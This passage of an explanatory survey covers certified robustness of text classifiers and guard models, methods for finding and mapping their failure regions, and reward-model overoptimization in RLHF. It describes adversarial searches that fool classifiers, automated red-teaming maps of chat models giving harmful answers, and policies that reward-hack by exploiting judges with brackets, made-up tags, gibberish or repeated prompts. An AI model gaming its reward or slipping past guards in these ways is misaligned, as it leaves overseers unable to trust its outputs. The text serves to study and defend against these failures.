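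Huang and colleagues tested the method on restaurant and film reviews, spam and unreliable news, with average lengths of 134 to 270 words. The average certified radius was over 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy on unchanged texts was at most 2% lower. They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a text of 230 words, that corresponds to only about five more replacements, because each one multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million.

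*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes copies of a text by replacing words with synonyms rather than deleting them. It discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted and takes a vote among the classifier's labels for the rest. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier and 1,000 copies per text, the average certified radius was 1.58 replaced words for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. An older method that hides words without replacing them reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. For the film reviews, the standard deviation was as large as the average, so many sentences must have had a radius of 0 or 1.

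These numbers may not be true guarantees, for two reasons. First, a language model shortens each text to its most informative words before certification, and the radius applies to the shortened text. Changing one word of the original may make the model choose different words, so the shortened text can change in several places. Second, the proof assumes that the replacement for a removed word depends only on the words that remain, but a synonym depends on the removed word itself. If someone has changed that word, the copies may still differ after the method replaces it.

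The method still resisted actual attacks better than its competitors. In tests with Vicuna, an open model, an attack called TextBugger succeeded on 41.3% of the film reviews with this method and 52.3% with the older one. But a radius of one or two words gives little protection, as the 41.3% success rate illustrates.

Certificates based on Lipschitz constants also exist for text. Huang and colleagues mention one by Rocamora and colleagues (2025) that needs no random copies. However, it works only for convolutional networks, an older design than the transformers behind current guards, and its accuracy and guarantees are much weaker.

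### What certificates leave out

A text certificate covers only inputs within a set number of edits, so a rephrasing with the same meaning can fall outside it. The two questions about quitting smoking are nine word edits apart, so a certificate for six edits doesn't apply to the pair. A user who rephrases a whole request easily exceeds any of the radii above. Huang and colleagues describe edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve the meaning.

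The certificate also covers edits that change the meaning. If a vote has a certified radius of one word for the sentence that calls the tablets safe with alcohol, it must give the same verdict when someone inserts "not". For a classifier that checks medical advice, the certificate would then guarantee an error on at least one of the two sentences. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with handwritten digits, so a larger certified radius isn't always better.

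A certificate guarantees that the verdict stays the same within the budget, but that verdict may be wrong. If a guard judges 99% of the shortened copies of a harmful request to be harmless, the calculation above certifies the wrong verdict for every version with up to six replaced words. Because their test sets have labels, researchers can avoid counting such cases by setting the radius to zero for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A company that screens live messages doesn't have labels, so it can't tell which certified verdicts are wrong.

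The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each text to classify it and another 4,000 to certify the result. A company that ran its guard model once per message, as is usual, would have no guarantee for that result.

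## How are failure regions found and mapped?

Certificates and sensitivity estimates describe how a model behaves near one input. To find out where else it fails, researchers can search for individual failures automatically, score every possible input, pay people to look for errors, or divide the inputs into a grid and record the worst failure in each cell. A search can prove that failures exist, but measuring how common they are requires a complete count or a large random sample.

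### Searching for one failure

An adversarial search repeatedly proposes changes to an input, scores each changed version with the model, and keeps the version that comes closest to causing an error.

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a film review is positive and calls the review negative below 0.5. It gives "A slow film with superb acting and a lovely ending" a probability of 0.90. A tester wants a version that people still read as positive but the classifier calls negative, using only replacements from a list of synonyms. A program first tries every replacement on the list, one at a time. Changing "superb" to "excellent" lowers the probability most, to 0.71, so the program keeps that change and tries the others again. In the second round, changing "lovely" to "sweet" lowers it to 0.58. In the third, changing "film" to "picture" lowers it to 0.46, and the classifier calls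 the review negative.

If six of the words have five synonyms each, the program scores 30 versions in the first round, 25 in the second and 20 in the third. Scoring every combination would take $6^6 = 46{,}656$ runs. The three rounds take only 75, but they skip most combinations and so can miss failures. If two replacements each raise the probability alone but lower it to 0.40 together, the program rejects both in the first round and never tries the pair. A search that keeps several versions per round misses fewer failures. If the tester has access to the model's gradients, the search can also focus on the most sensitive words, as the search for preference reversals in reward models did.

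A successful search finds one failure but gives little information about the region around it. Suppose 3 of the 46,656 versions fool one classifier and 20,000 fool another. Because the search stops at the first failure, it can return one misjudged review for each classifier, and the two results can look alike. The distance to that failure is also only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one.

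### Counting the failures

Exact checkers have the same drawback, as Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, point out. Such a checker returns either one counterexample or a proof that none exists, so it can't rank two networks that both have at least one failure. Marzari and colleagues therefore define a violation rate:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{number of inputs that break the rule}}{\text{number of all inputs under consideration}}$$

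One exact method runs a checker twice on the whole input space, once to look for an input that breaks a given rule and once to look for an input that obeys it. If the checker finds both, the method cuts the space in half and repeats the test on each half. It stops when every piece contains only inputs that obey the rule or only inputs that break it, then adds up the sizes of the pieces that break it.

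Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1 and fails below 0.375. The method first splits the range at 0.5 and finds no failures in the upper half. The lower half is mixed, so the method splits it at 0.25, and then splits the remaining mixed piece, from 0.25 to 0.5, at 0.375. The failing pieces have lengths of 0.25 and 0.125, so the violation rate is 37.5%. In the paper's example, a small network with two inputs breaks its rule on 8,951 of 10,201 grid points, or 87.7%.

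The method has to keep splitting every piece that the boundary crosses. If a space with $d$ inputs is cut into pieces one eighth as wide as the whole, a slanted boundary across the whole space passes through at least $8^{d-1}$ of them, which is 4,096 pieces for five inputs and about 134 million for ten. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, so a fast method for it could also be used to count the solutions to every problem whose solutions are easy to check. For larger networks, they offer a faster randomised method that cuts the space down until an exact count is feasible, then scales the result back up to get a lower bound on the violation rate that holds with high probability.

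The share of inputs on which a network fails doesn't show where the failures are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) therefore proposes listing all the areas of the input space in which a network satisfies a given rule.

For text, even an exact violation rate would be hard to interpret because it gives every input the same weight, and nearly all sequences of 100 tokens are gibberish that no user would send. A guard could have a tiny violation rate over all such sequences and still be wrong about a tenth of real messages.

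### Scoring every possible answer

Researchers can score every possible text when the texts are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten openly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model based on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers, and each model based on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

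A complete list of scores can contain reversals that nobody was looking for. One Llama-based reward model with three billion parameters scores "opportunity" (2.41) above "love" (2.28), but when both words are capitalized, it scores "Love" (2.67) above "Opportunity" (2.64). Neither answer is objectively correct, so the reversal is arbitrary rather than wrong, and both margins are small.

The models also disagreed with each other and with people. The human data came from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of items from Wikipedia. The team measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between two reward models, $\tau$ averaged 0.55, meaning they agreed on about 78% of pairs. Between a model and the website's users, it averaged 0.29, or agreement on about 65%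 of pairs. Some disagreement with the users is to be expected, because they are not a representative sample of people and they saw pictures that the models did not.

In one clear failure, the models ranked "Black people" 6,591st on average among more than 7,300 items, while users ranked the term about 200th. Words for minority groups were also among the lowest-scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves. A complete list can expose problems that a tester would not have thought to look for.

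The team also asked for the best and the worst thing ever. A good answer to one question should usually be a bad answer to the other, but non-committal answers such as "depends" scored well on both. Common words tended to get higher rewards than rare ones, which the team compares to people's tendency to like what they have seen often. The evidence that the models favor common words is mixed. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best" and in seven for "worst", but after the team accounted for how positive or negative each word is, it was significant in two models for "best" and in eight for "worst". This suggests that for "best", most of the apparent preference for common words was a preference for positive ones.

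A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced some of the disagreement to the language models that reward models are built on. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference also appeared when the team trained reward models on identical data, and it was already present in the underlying language models before reward training. The comparisons in the training data evidently leave many rankings undetermined, so those rankings depend on the language model's existing biases.

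Scoring every possible answer quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. A computer that scores 10,000 answers per second needs 13 seconds for all 128,000 one-token answers, 19 days for all two-token answers and about 6,600 years for all three-token answers. For longer answers, the 2025 study used adversarial search instead. For a Gemma-based model with two billion parameters, the search found a three-token answer with a reward of 9.4, while the best single token had 4.6. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 4.8 corresponds to a preference of about 99% for the three-token answer. The one-token list therefore doesn't show how high rewards can go. Many of the high-scoring longer answers were ungrammatical.

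### Comparing a network with a complete reference

Enumeration is most informative when someone already knows the right output for every input. This is the case for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance for every combination of distance, angles, speeds and time on a grid, and stored it in five tables, one for each possible previous piece of advice. The grid sizes multiply to

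$$10 \times 41 \times 39 \times 39 \times 12 \times 12 = 89{,}799{,}840$$

states per table. The tables take up several gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace them. Each network has only five inputs.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of these networks with the tables. The networks matched the table in 92–99% of states where it advises no manoeuvre, but in only 57–70% of states where it advises a turn. An average would hide this difference because most states need no manoeuvre. For example, if 95% of states need none, a network that agrees on 98% of those and 60% of the rest has an overall agreement of 96%.

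Not all of the disagreements are dangerous, because advising a weak left turn instead of a strong one also counts as a disagreement. Each network covers only a limited range of times until the aircraft reach the same height. Boniol and colleagues don't specify whether they tested each network only within its own range. If they didn't, part of the disagreement comes from using networks on states they weren't meant to handle.

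Developers can use such a comparison to repair the system, and some designs keep the original table for states where the network is unreliable. Boniol and colleagues instead compress the tables without loss, which avoids the networks' errors entirely. Neither option exists for a guard model, because nobody has a table with the right verdict on every possible message.

### People searching with tools

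Where no reference exists, people have to judge whether an output is wrong. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project in which people also searched for the failures. The team, at the non-profit Redwood Research, trained a classifier to filter sentences that continue a story. A sentence counted as a failure if it described an injury to a character and the classifier let it through.

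The team paid contractors to write examples of such failures. Some worked by hand, and others used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The team added the failures and automatic paraphrases of the handwritten ones to the training data, then had the contractors attack the retrained classifier. The table shows the average number of minutes a contractor needed to find one failure.

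| Classifier | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 | 13 |
| After adversarial training | 44 | 26 |

Random testing could not detect this improvement. Among 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the four versions of the classifier missed 2, 3, 2 and 2 of them. With two misses in 2,447, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. To show reliably that the rate had halved, the team would probably have needed a million snippets or more. Random testing also finds failures slowly. At two misses in 100,033 snippets, someone reading one snippet every ten seconds would need about 139 hours to find each failure.

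The minutes measure the effort of finding a failure, not how many failures there are, and they depend on who is searching. Researchers on the team used the same tool to write more blatant failures than the contractors did, because they searched differently. The contractors' failures were often borderline, especially against the retrained classifiers. Contractors could also move any distance from an existing text, so the failures they found need not be close to any input that the classifier gets right.

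Texts that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so the remaining failures were mostly old ones that retraining had not fixed, and few were new.

### Maps that keep the worst case

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, tried to map whole failure regions instead of collecting single failures. They studied chat models that give harmful answers, not safety classifiers. But a chat model also has a boundary between the requests it refuses and those it answers, and the same method would work on a safety classifier's score.

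A language model rates each prompt from 0 to 1 on two aspects of its wording. These ratings place the prompt in one of 625 cells on a 25 by 25 grid. An automated search sends 15,000 prompts to the model under test, and two other language models score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. Each cell keeps only the prompt whose answer scored highest, and counts as a failure if that score is above 0.5. Cells that no prompt reaches stay empty.

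| Model | Filled cells | Cells above 0.5 | Share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 394 | 370 | 94% |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 227 | 146 | 64% |
| GPT-5 mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

These percentages overstate the failure rate per prompt because each cell keeps only the worst of many tries. The guards' results were inflated in the same way, since an answer counted as flipped if any one paraphrase flipped it. With 15,000 prompts across 394 cells, each cell gets about 38, so even if each prompt had an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, about 54% of the cells would count as failures.

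The chat models also sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a prompt that produced one harmful answer might get a refusal the next time, but the harmful answer stays on the map.

The share of failing cells depends on the search as well as the model. A different automated search with the same budget filled 395 cells for gpt-oss, and only 73 (18%) were above the threshold. Results can also vary a lot from run to run. In smaller tests with 3,000 prompts, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 128 failing cells over three runs, with a standard deviation of 84.

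The finding of no failures for GPT-5 mini depends on the threshold. Its highest score was exactly 0.50 and its average was 0.47, so a slightly lower threshold would have turned many cells into failures. When *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) mapped the same model in a small test with a threshold of 0.30, 7 of the 14 filled cells were above it. The 0.50 ceiling may come from the scoring, which appears to give equal weight to the two judges' votes and their stated probabilities. If so, an answer that neither judge votes unsafe can't score above 0.50, whatever probabilities they state. GPT-5 mini was probably much safer than the other two models, but its scores just below 0.5 don't show that its answers were moderately harmful.

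A prompt's position on the map is also a language model's judgement. Two prompts in the same cell can ask about entirely different things, so a difference between neighbouring cells is not a flip between nearly identical inputs. Munshi and colleagues interpret sudden changes between rows of the map as thresholds in the chat model's behaviour, but the changes could also come from the language model that assigns the coordinates, for example if it chooses round values too often.

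### Do the regions survive every defence?

Munshi and colleagues also claim that no continuous defence can remove the regions they mapped. A defence here is a program that rewrites prompts before the chat model receives them, but it must leave safe prompts unchanged. It is continuous if it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways.

The claim builds on a theorem from Bhatt and colleagues. Suppose, for example, that each prompt is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, its harm score is also $x$, and the threshold is 0.5. The defence leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe, so by continuity it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. No continuous defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged can therefore bring every score below the threshold.

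This theorem is correct, but it still allows a defence to make almost every unsafe prompt safe. In the example, a defence could replace every $x$ above 0.5 with $1 - x$, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 1 becomes 0. This defence is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe except the point 0.5. Proving that an entire region stays unsafe requires stronger assumptions.

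Munshi and colleagues use a limit that depends on distance. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the harm score $f$, and let $K$ be the largest factor by which the defence $D$ stretches the distance between two prompts. If a prompt $x$ lies at a distance $d$ from a threshold point that the defence leaves in place, the rewritten prompt lies at most $Kd$ from that point. Its score can therefore be at most $LKd$ below the threshold $\tau$:

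$$f(D(x)) \ge \tau - LKd$$

The team tested three defences on Llama 3 8B, found no violation of this limit and presented the result as confirmation. But its own estimates make a violation practically impossible, so any defence would have passed. It put $L$ at 6.75 and $K$ at between 13.14 and 22.95. With the smallest $K$, $LK$ is about 89, so the limit reaches zero at a distance of $0.5/89 \approx 0.006$. Beyond that it is negative, and a harm score can't be negative. Each cell is 0.04 wide, so the limit is about −3 for a prompt one cell away from the threshold point.

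Continuity also barely constrains the defence on this map, because with $K = 22.95$ it can move two prompts from one cell apart to 0.92 apart, nearly the full width of the map.

The measured results are more informative than the limit. The table gives the number of failing cells with each defence, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Defence | $K$ | Filled cells | Cells above 0.5 | Share of filled cells |
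|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 394 | 370 | 94% |
| Filter for unusual text | 21.39 | 329 | about 310 | 94% |
| Automatic paraphrasing | 22.95 | 318 | about 283 | 89% |
| Rewriting according to written principles | 13.14 | 117 | about 107 | 92% |

Munshi and colleagues emphasise the last column, the share of filled cells that fail, which hardly changes. But rewriting according to principles reduced the number of failing cells from 370 to about 107, and only 27.3% of the original failing cells still failed. The share stayed high because the number of filled cells fell almost as fast. Some cells may be empty because the defence kept every answer from scoring high enough to count, and others because the search never reached them. The experiment shows that none of the three defences removed every failure, but it doesn't show that the regions are "invariant".

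The team also gives a condition under which a region should survive, $G > \ell(K+1)$, where $\ell$ is the largest change in the harm score per unit of distance that the defence moves a prompt. In the theorem from Bhatt and colleagues, $G$ is a slope that measures how steeply harm rises at the boundary. The condition makes sense there because the defence can move a prompt at distance $d$ by at most $(K+1)d$, which lowers its score by at most $\ell(K+1)d$. If harm rises faster than that, the prompt stays unsafe.

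Munshi and colleagues instead define $G$ as a margin, the gap between the threshold and the lowest score in the region, and estimate it at 0.375. A margin is a difference in score, so comparing it with a slope makes no sense. Even if the comparison were valid, the condition would require $\ell$ to be below $0.375/14.14 \approx 0.027$ for the defence with the smallest $K$. Moving a prompt from one corner of the map to the opposite one would then change its harm score by less than 0.04. The condition can therefore hold only for a defence too weak to bring any prompt from the region below the threshold.

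Bhatt and colleagues' own tests of their theorem have a similar weakness. They mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo and found 82 filled cells, 66 of them above the threshold. In the main test, the defence left every prompt unchanged, so all 66 cells naturally stayed unsafe. They then simulated defences that move an unsafe cell towards a safe one by a limited number of steps on the grid:

| Largest allowed move, in cells | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
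|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells still above the threshold | 66 | 55 | 47 | 29 | 3 | 0 |

A defence with enough reach removed every failure. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because these defences don't meet its condition. One defence that changed the prompts did meet the condition. It left 68 cells unsafe on a slightly smoothed version of the map, including 3 that the theorem had correctly predicted. However, the researchers had designed this defence to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which harm decreases.

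Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorems cover only a single continuous program that rewrites prompts. The theorems don't cover further training of the chat model, filters on its answers, or classifiers that reject a prompt outright, as many guard models do.

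## What happens when a system is trained against a reward model that has such regions?

Training a policy on a reward model works like an adversarial search, even if nobody is looking for errors, because a wrongly high score reinforces an answer as much as a deserved one. A reward model error too rare to show up in a test set can therefore end up affecting most of the policy's answers.

### How selection makes rare errors common

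The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of average quality but scores far above every ordinary answer. The chance that at least one of the $n$ answers is of this kind is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

which is 1.6% for 16 answers and 63% for 1,000. The reward model's error rate is 0.1% in both cases.

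The table shows the average quality of the selected answer, assuming that the reward model is otherwise perfect and that quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Answers per prompt | Chance that the selected answer is a flawed one | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

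Rare errors alone are thus enough to make quality rise at first and then fall back to where it started.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so it can go further than selection. Developers usually limit it with a penalty on the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. If $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy under the penalty is

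$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the flawed answers again make up 0.1% of the original policy's output and all other answers have equal rewards. If the flawed answers score $5\beta$ higher than the others, the best policy produces them 13% of the time. This share rises to 52% at $7\beta$ and 96% at $10\beta$.

### A rise and then a fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score of the resulting answers. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

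$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now fitted constants. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-n score peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to about 147 answers per prompt, and the whole gain is gone at $d = 4$. The team chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

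Policy size hardly affected where the peak occurred, and training the proxy on more data raised gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also point out that ordinary noise can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is, on average, a gain in gold reward. Optimisation then helps less than the proxy score suggests, but it doesn't make answers worse. So either the noise has a different distribution, as with the rare large errors in the first table, or the proxy's errors depend on what it is scoring.

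KL divergence is also a poor measure of how much a policy exploits a flaw. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for 16 answers. A different policy with the same divergence could produce the flawed answers from the first example 36% of the time, compared with 1.6% for best-of-16 sampling.

A follow-up asks how the limit on divergence should depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward is at most

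$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ the KL limit, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1\%$, the logarithm is 8.7, so divergence beyond 8.7 can't raise this ceiling. Ten times as much data would raise it by only 12%. The same general form, with fitted constants, explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, however, so in this theory two nearly identical answers have no more in common than any other two.

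### Errors that the first policy never meets

A policy can perform well even though the reward model it was trained on is badly wrong on inputs the policy doesn't visit. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned a reward model from comparisons while training a first agent on it, then froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

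In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training the first agent for longer improved that agent but made the new agents worse. This is probably because a well-trained agent mostly produces good runs, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons that involve bad ones. A new agent starts out with bad runs, where the reward is unreliable.

A second experiment used a small grid with two rooms, where the agent was supposed to stay in the inner room. The first agents rarely went outside it, so the data barely constrained the reward there, and single reward networks sometimes assigned very high values to outside positions. Some new agents trained on them therefore earned almost nothing by the true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first one. These tasks are much simpler than writing text, and the team doesn't claim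 that averaging would work at scale.

### Why low training error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this problem. It measures a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. It calls a training distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most $\epsilon$ on it leads to an optimised policy with regret below a chosen limit $L$. Errors are measured relative to the range of the true reward.

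Their first result is positive. If the training distribution gives every possible answer some probability, a small enough $\epsilon$ makes it safe. For a single prompt with one answer, the condition simplifies to

$$\epsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \min_y D(y)$$

where $D(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ in the training data. If the rarest answer has a probability of one in a billion and $L$ is 0.1, the average error has to be below about $7 \times 10^{-11}$. No developer could train or test a reward model to that precision. The condition is also nearly as loose as it can be, since the team proves that it can't improve on it by more than a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

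The negative result is that a training distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and the answers it gives together have a probability below $\epsilon$ in the data. The proof constructs a reward model that is correct except on those answers. For example, suppose true rewards range from 0 to 1 and a harmful style of answer, with a true reward of 0, makes up 0.1% of the data. A reward model that gives this style 1.1 and is otherwise perfect has an average error of 0.0011, but the policy that maximises it always answers in the harmful style and has a regret of 1.

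Adding examples of that style helps only until another style becomes rare. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies whose answers don't overlap, no training distribution is safe, because at least one policy's answers must make up a share of $\epsilon$ or less of the distribution. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, a thousand distinct harmful styles are enough. Fluri and colleagues think this is realistic for chatbots, since a user can ask for the same harmful content in many languages and formats.

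A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. With the penalty, the policy adopts a rare answer only if its reward is much higher than the rest, by about $14\beta$ for an answer with a probability of one in a million. But the reward model's error on comparisons barely depends on how high a wrong reward is. Once the reward model is almost certain of the wrong preference, its preference probability is off by nearly 1, and a higher reward can't make that error much worse. Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF with a KL penalty is still unsafe if, for every prompt, the original policy gives a low enough probability to at least one bad answer.

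These theorems show that a bad reward model with low error exists, but not that training would produce one. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that deep learning usually does better than its worst case. How often training goes wrong in practice is an empirical question.

### Training a policy to find the errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) deliberately search for such errors in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy to write answers that the target reward model overrates. The obstacle is that nobody has labelled these answers as bad.

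The method gets around this with a second reward model. If $R_1$ is the target and $R_2$ the other model, the adversarial policy earns

$$R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y)$$

as long as $R_1$ is above the average that the original policy's answers receive for that prompt. Otherwise it earns much less. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that both models score 1 earns −9, while one that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the second model earns 31. The policy therefore learns to write answers on which the two models strongly disagree.

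A filter then keeps only answers that still score above average on the target and whose disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the usual level. For ordinary answers, disagreement between the models is almost unrelated to quality (its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05). For the adversarial answers the correlation was −0.70, so strong disagreement is a useful warning sign even though mild disagreement is not.

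Four people who didn't know the source of the answers checked 50 pairs per method. The table shows how often their choice of the better answer differed from the target's. "Synonyms" replaces individual words, and "long training" trains a policy on the target for three times the number of steps that gives the best result.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Synonyms | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|
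| Skywork-Reward-Gemma, 27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The Skywork reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. Language models were unreliable judges of whether an attack had succeeded. Llama 405B judged attacks on the 70B model successful in only 24% of cases, compared with 83% for people.

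To repair a reward model, the team pairs each adversarial answer with an above-average ordinary one, labels the ordinary one as better, and adds about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then retrain the model from scratch. After they repeat the process once, the attack no longer works. Policies trained on the repaired model improved for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell as policies trained on the original.

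The best quality reached during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit is that developers can be less precise about when to stop. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made results worse, probably because the adversarial answers resemble one another. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. It also can't find errors that both reward models share, because the models don't disagree about them.

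### Steering the policy away from steep places

Two methods from 2026 leave the reward model as it is and change how the policy learns from it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that wrongly high rewards are often sharp peaks. (Reward hacking is their term for a policy that gains reward without giving better answers.) If $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters and $J(\phi)$ for its average reward, training maximises

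$$J(\phi) - \gamma \, \|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

The second term penalises policies whose average reward would change a lot if their parameters changed slightly. The gradient is zero at the top of a peak in average reward, however sharp the peak, so the penalty acts mainly on the slopes around it. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the program calculates the gradient, moves the policy's parameters a small step along it and calculates the gradient again. The reward model stays the same, and the program reuses the answers it has already generated.

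The theory connects this to wrong rewards. A policy in a flat place tends to produce pairs of similar answers with similar rewards. If the true reward also changes only gradually, the reward model must be wrong about at least one of two similar answers that it scores very differently. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers can differ by at most 0.4, but the reward model puts them 3 apart. If a fraction p of the pairs the policy produces are like this, they add at least 0.25p to the average training loss. The proof assumes continuous actions and a measure of distance between them, neither of which language models provide.

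The experiments are more convincing than the theory. The team trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a weak language model as the judge. The table shows the percentage of test problems the policies actually solved.

| Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
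| 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the larger policy almost entirely stopped solving problems. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies exploit the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. In a run with the smaller policy, the gradient norm rose as the exploitation began. The gradient penalty also did best at all three policy sizes on ordinary instructions with a learned reward model, but its gain over a KL penalty was only 1.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

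The method can't protect against regions where the reward is wrong but flat. Ackermann and colleagues say that it could even push a policy towards them, and that a developer monitoring the gradient norm would see nothing unusual.

### Discounting answers whose sign could change

The second method, from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), works on each answer separately. During training, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A reward error that changes the sign of an answer's advantage therefore moves that answer's probability in the wrong direction.

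The method asks how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move before the sign changed. If $A$ is the advantage, $h$ the answer's final hidden state and $\bar{h}$ the group's average hidden state, that distance is

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\|h - \bar{h}\|_2}$$

This is again a margin divided by a sensitivity. Training then multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the weights the developer wants to allow for.

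For example, two answers might each have an advantage of 0.6. The first has a hidden state at a distance of 3 from the average, so $\Delta$ is 0.2. The second is at a distance of 12, so $\Delta$ is 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first gets a factor of 0.5, so training still makes it more likely. The second gets a factor of −1, so training makes it less likely even though its reward was above average. The method therefore shrinks some signals and reverses the least reliable ones. In some experiments, Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ so that the signal was reversed for 40% of the answers.

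The table compares the method with unmodified training and with the best of three rival methods. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which a separate, stronger model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Before training | Unmodified training | Best rival | Sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
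| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
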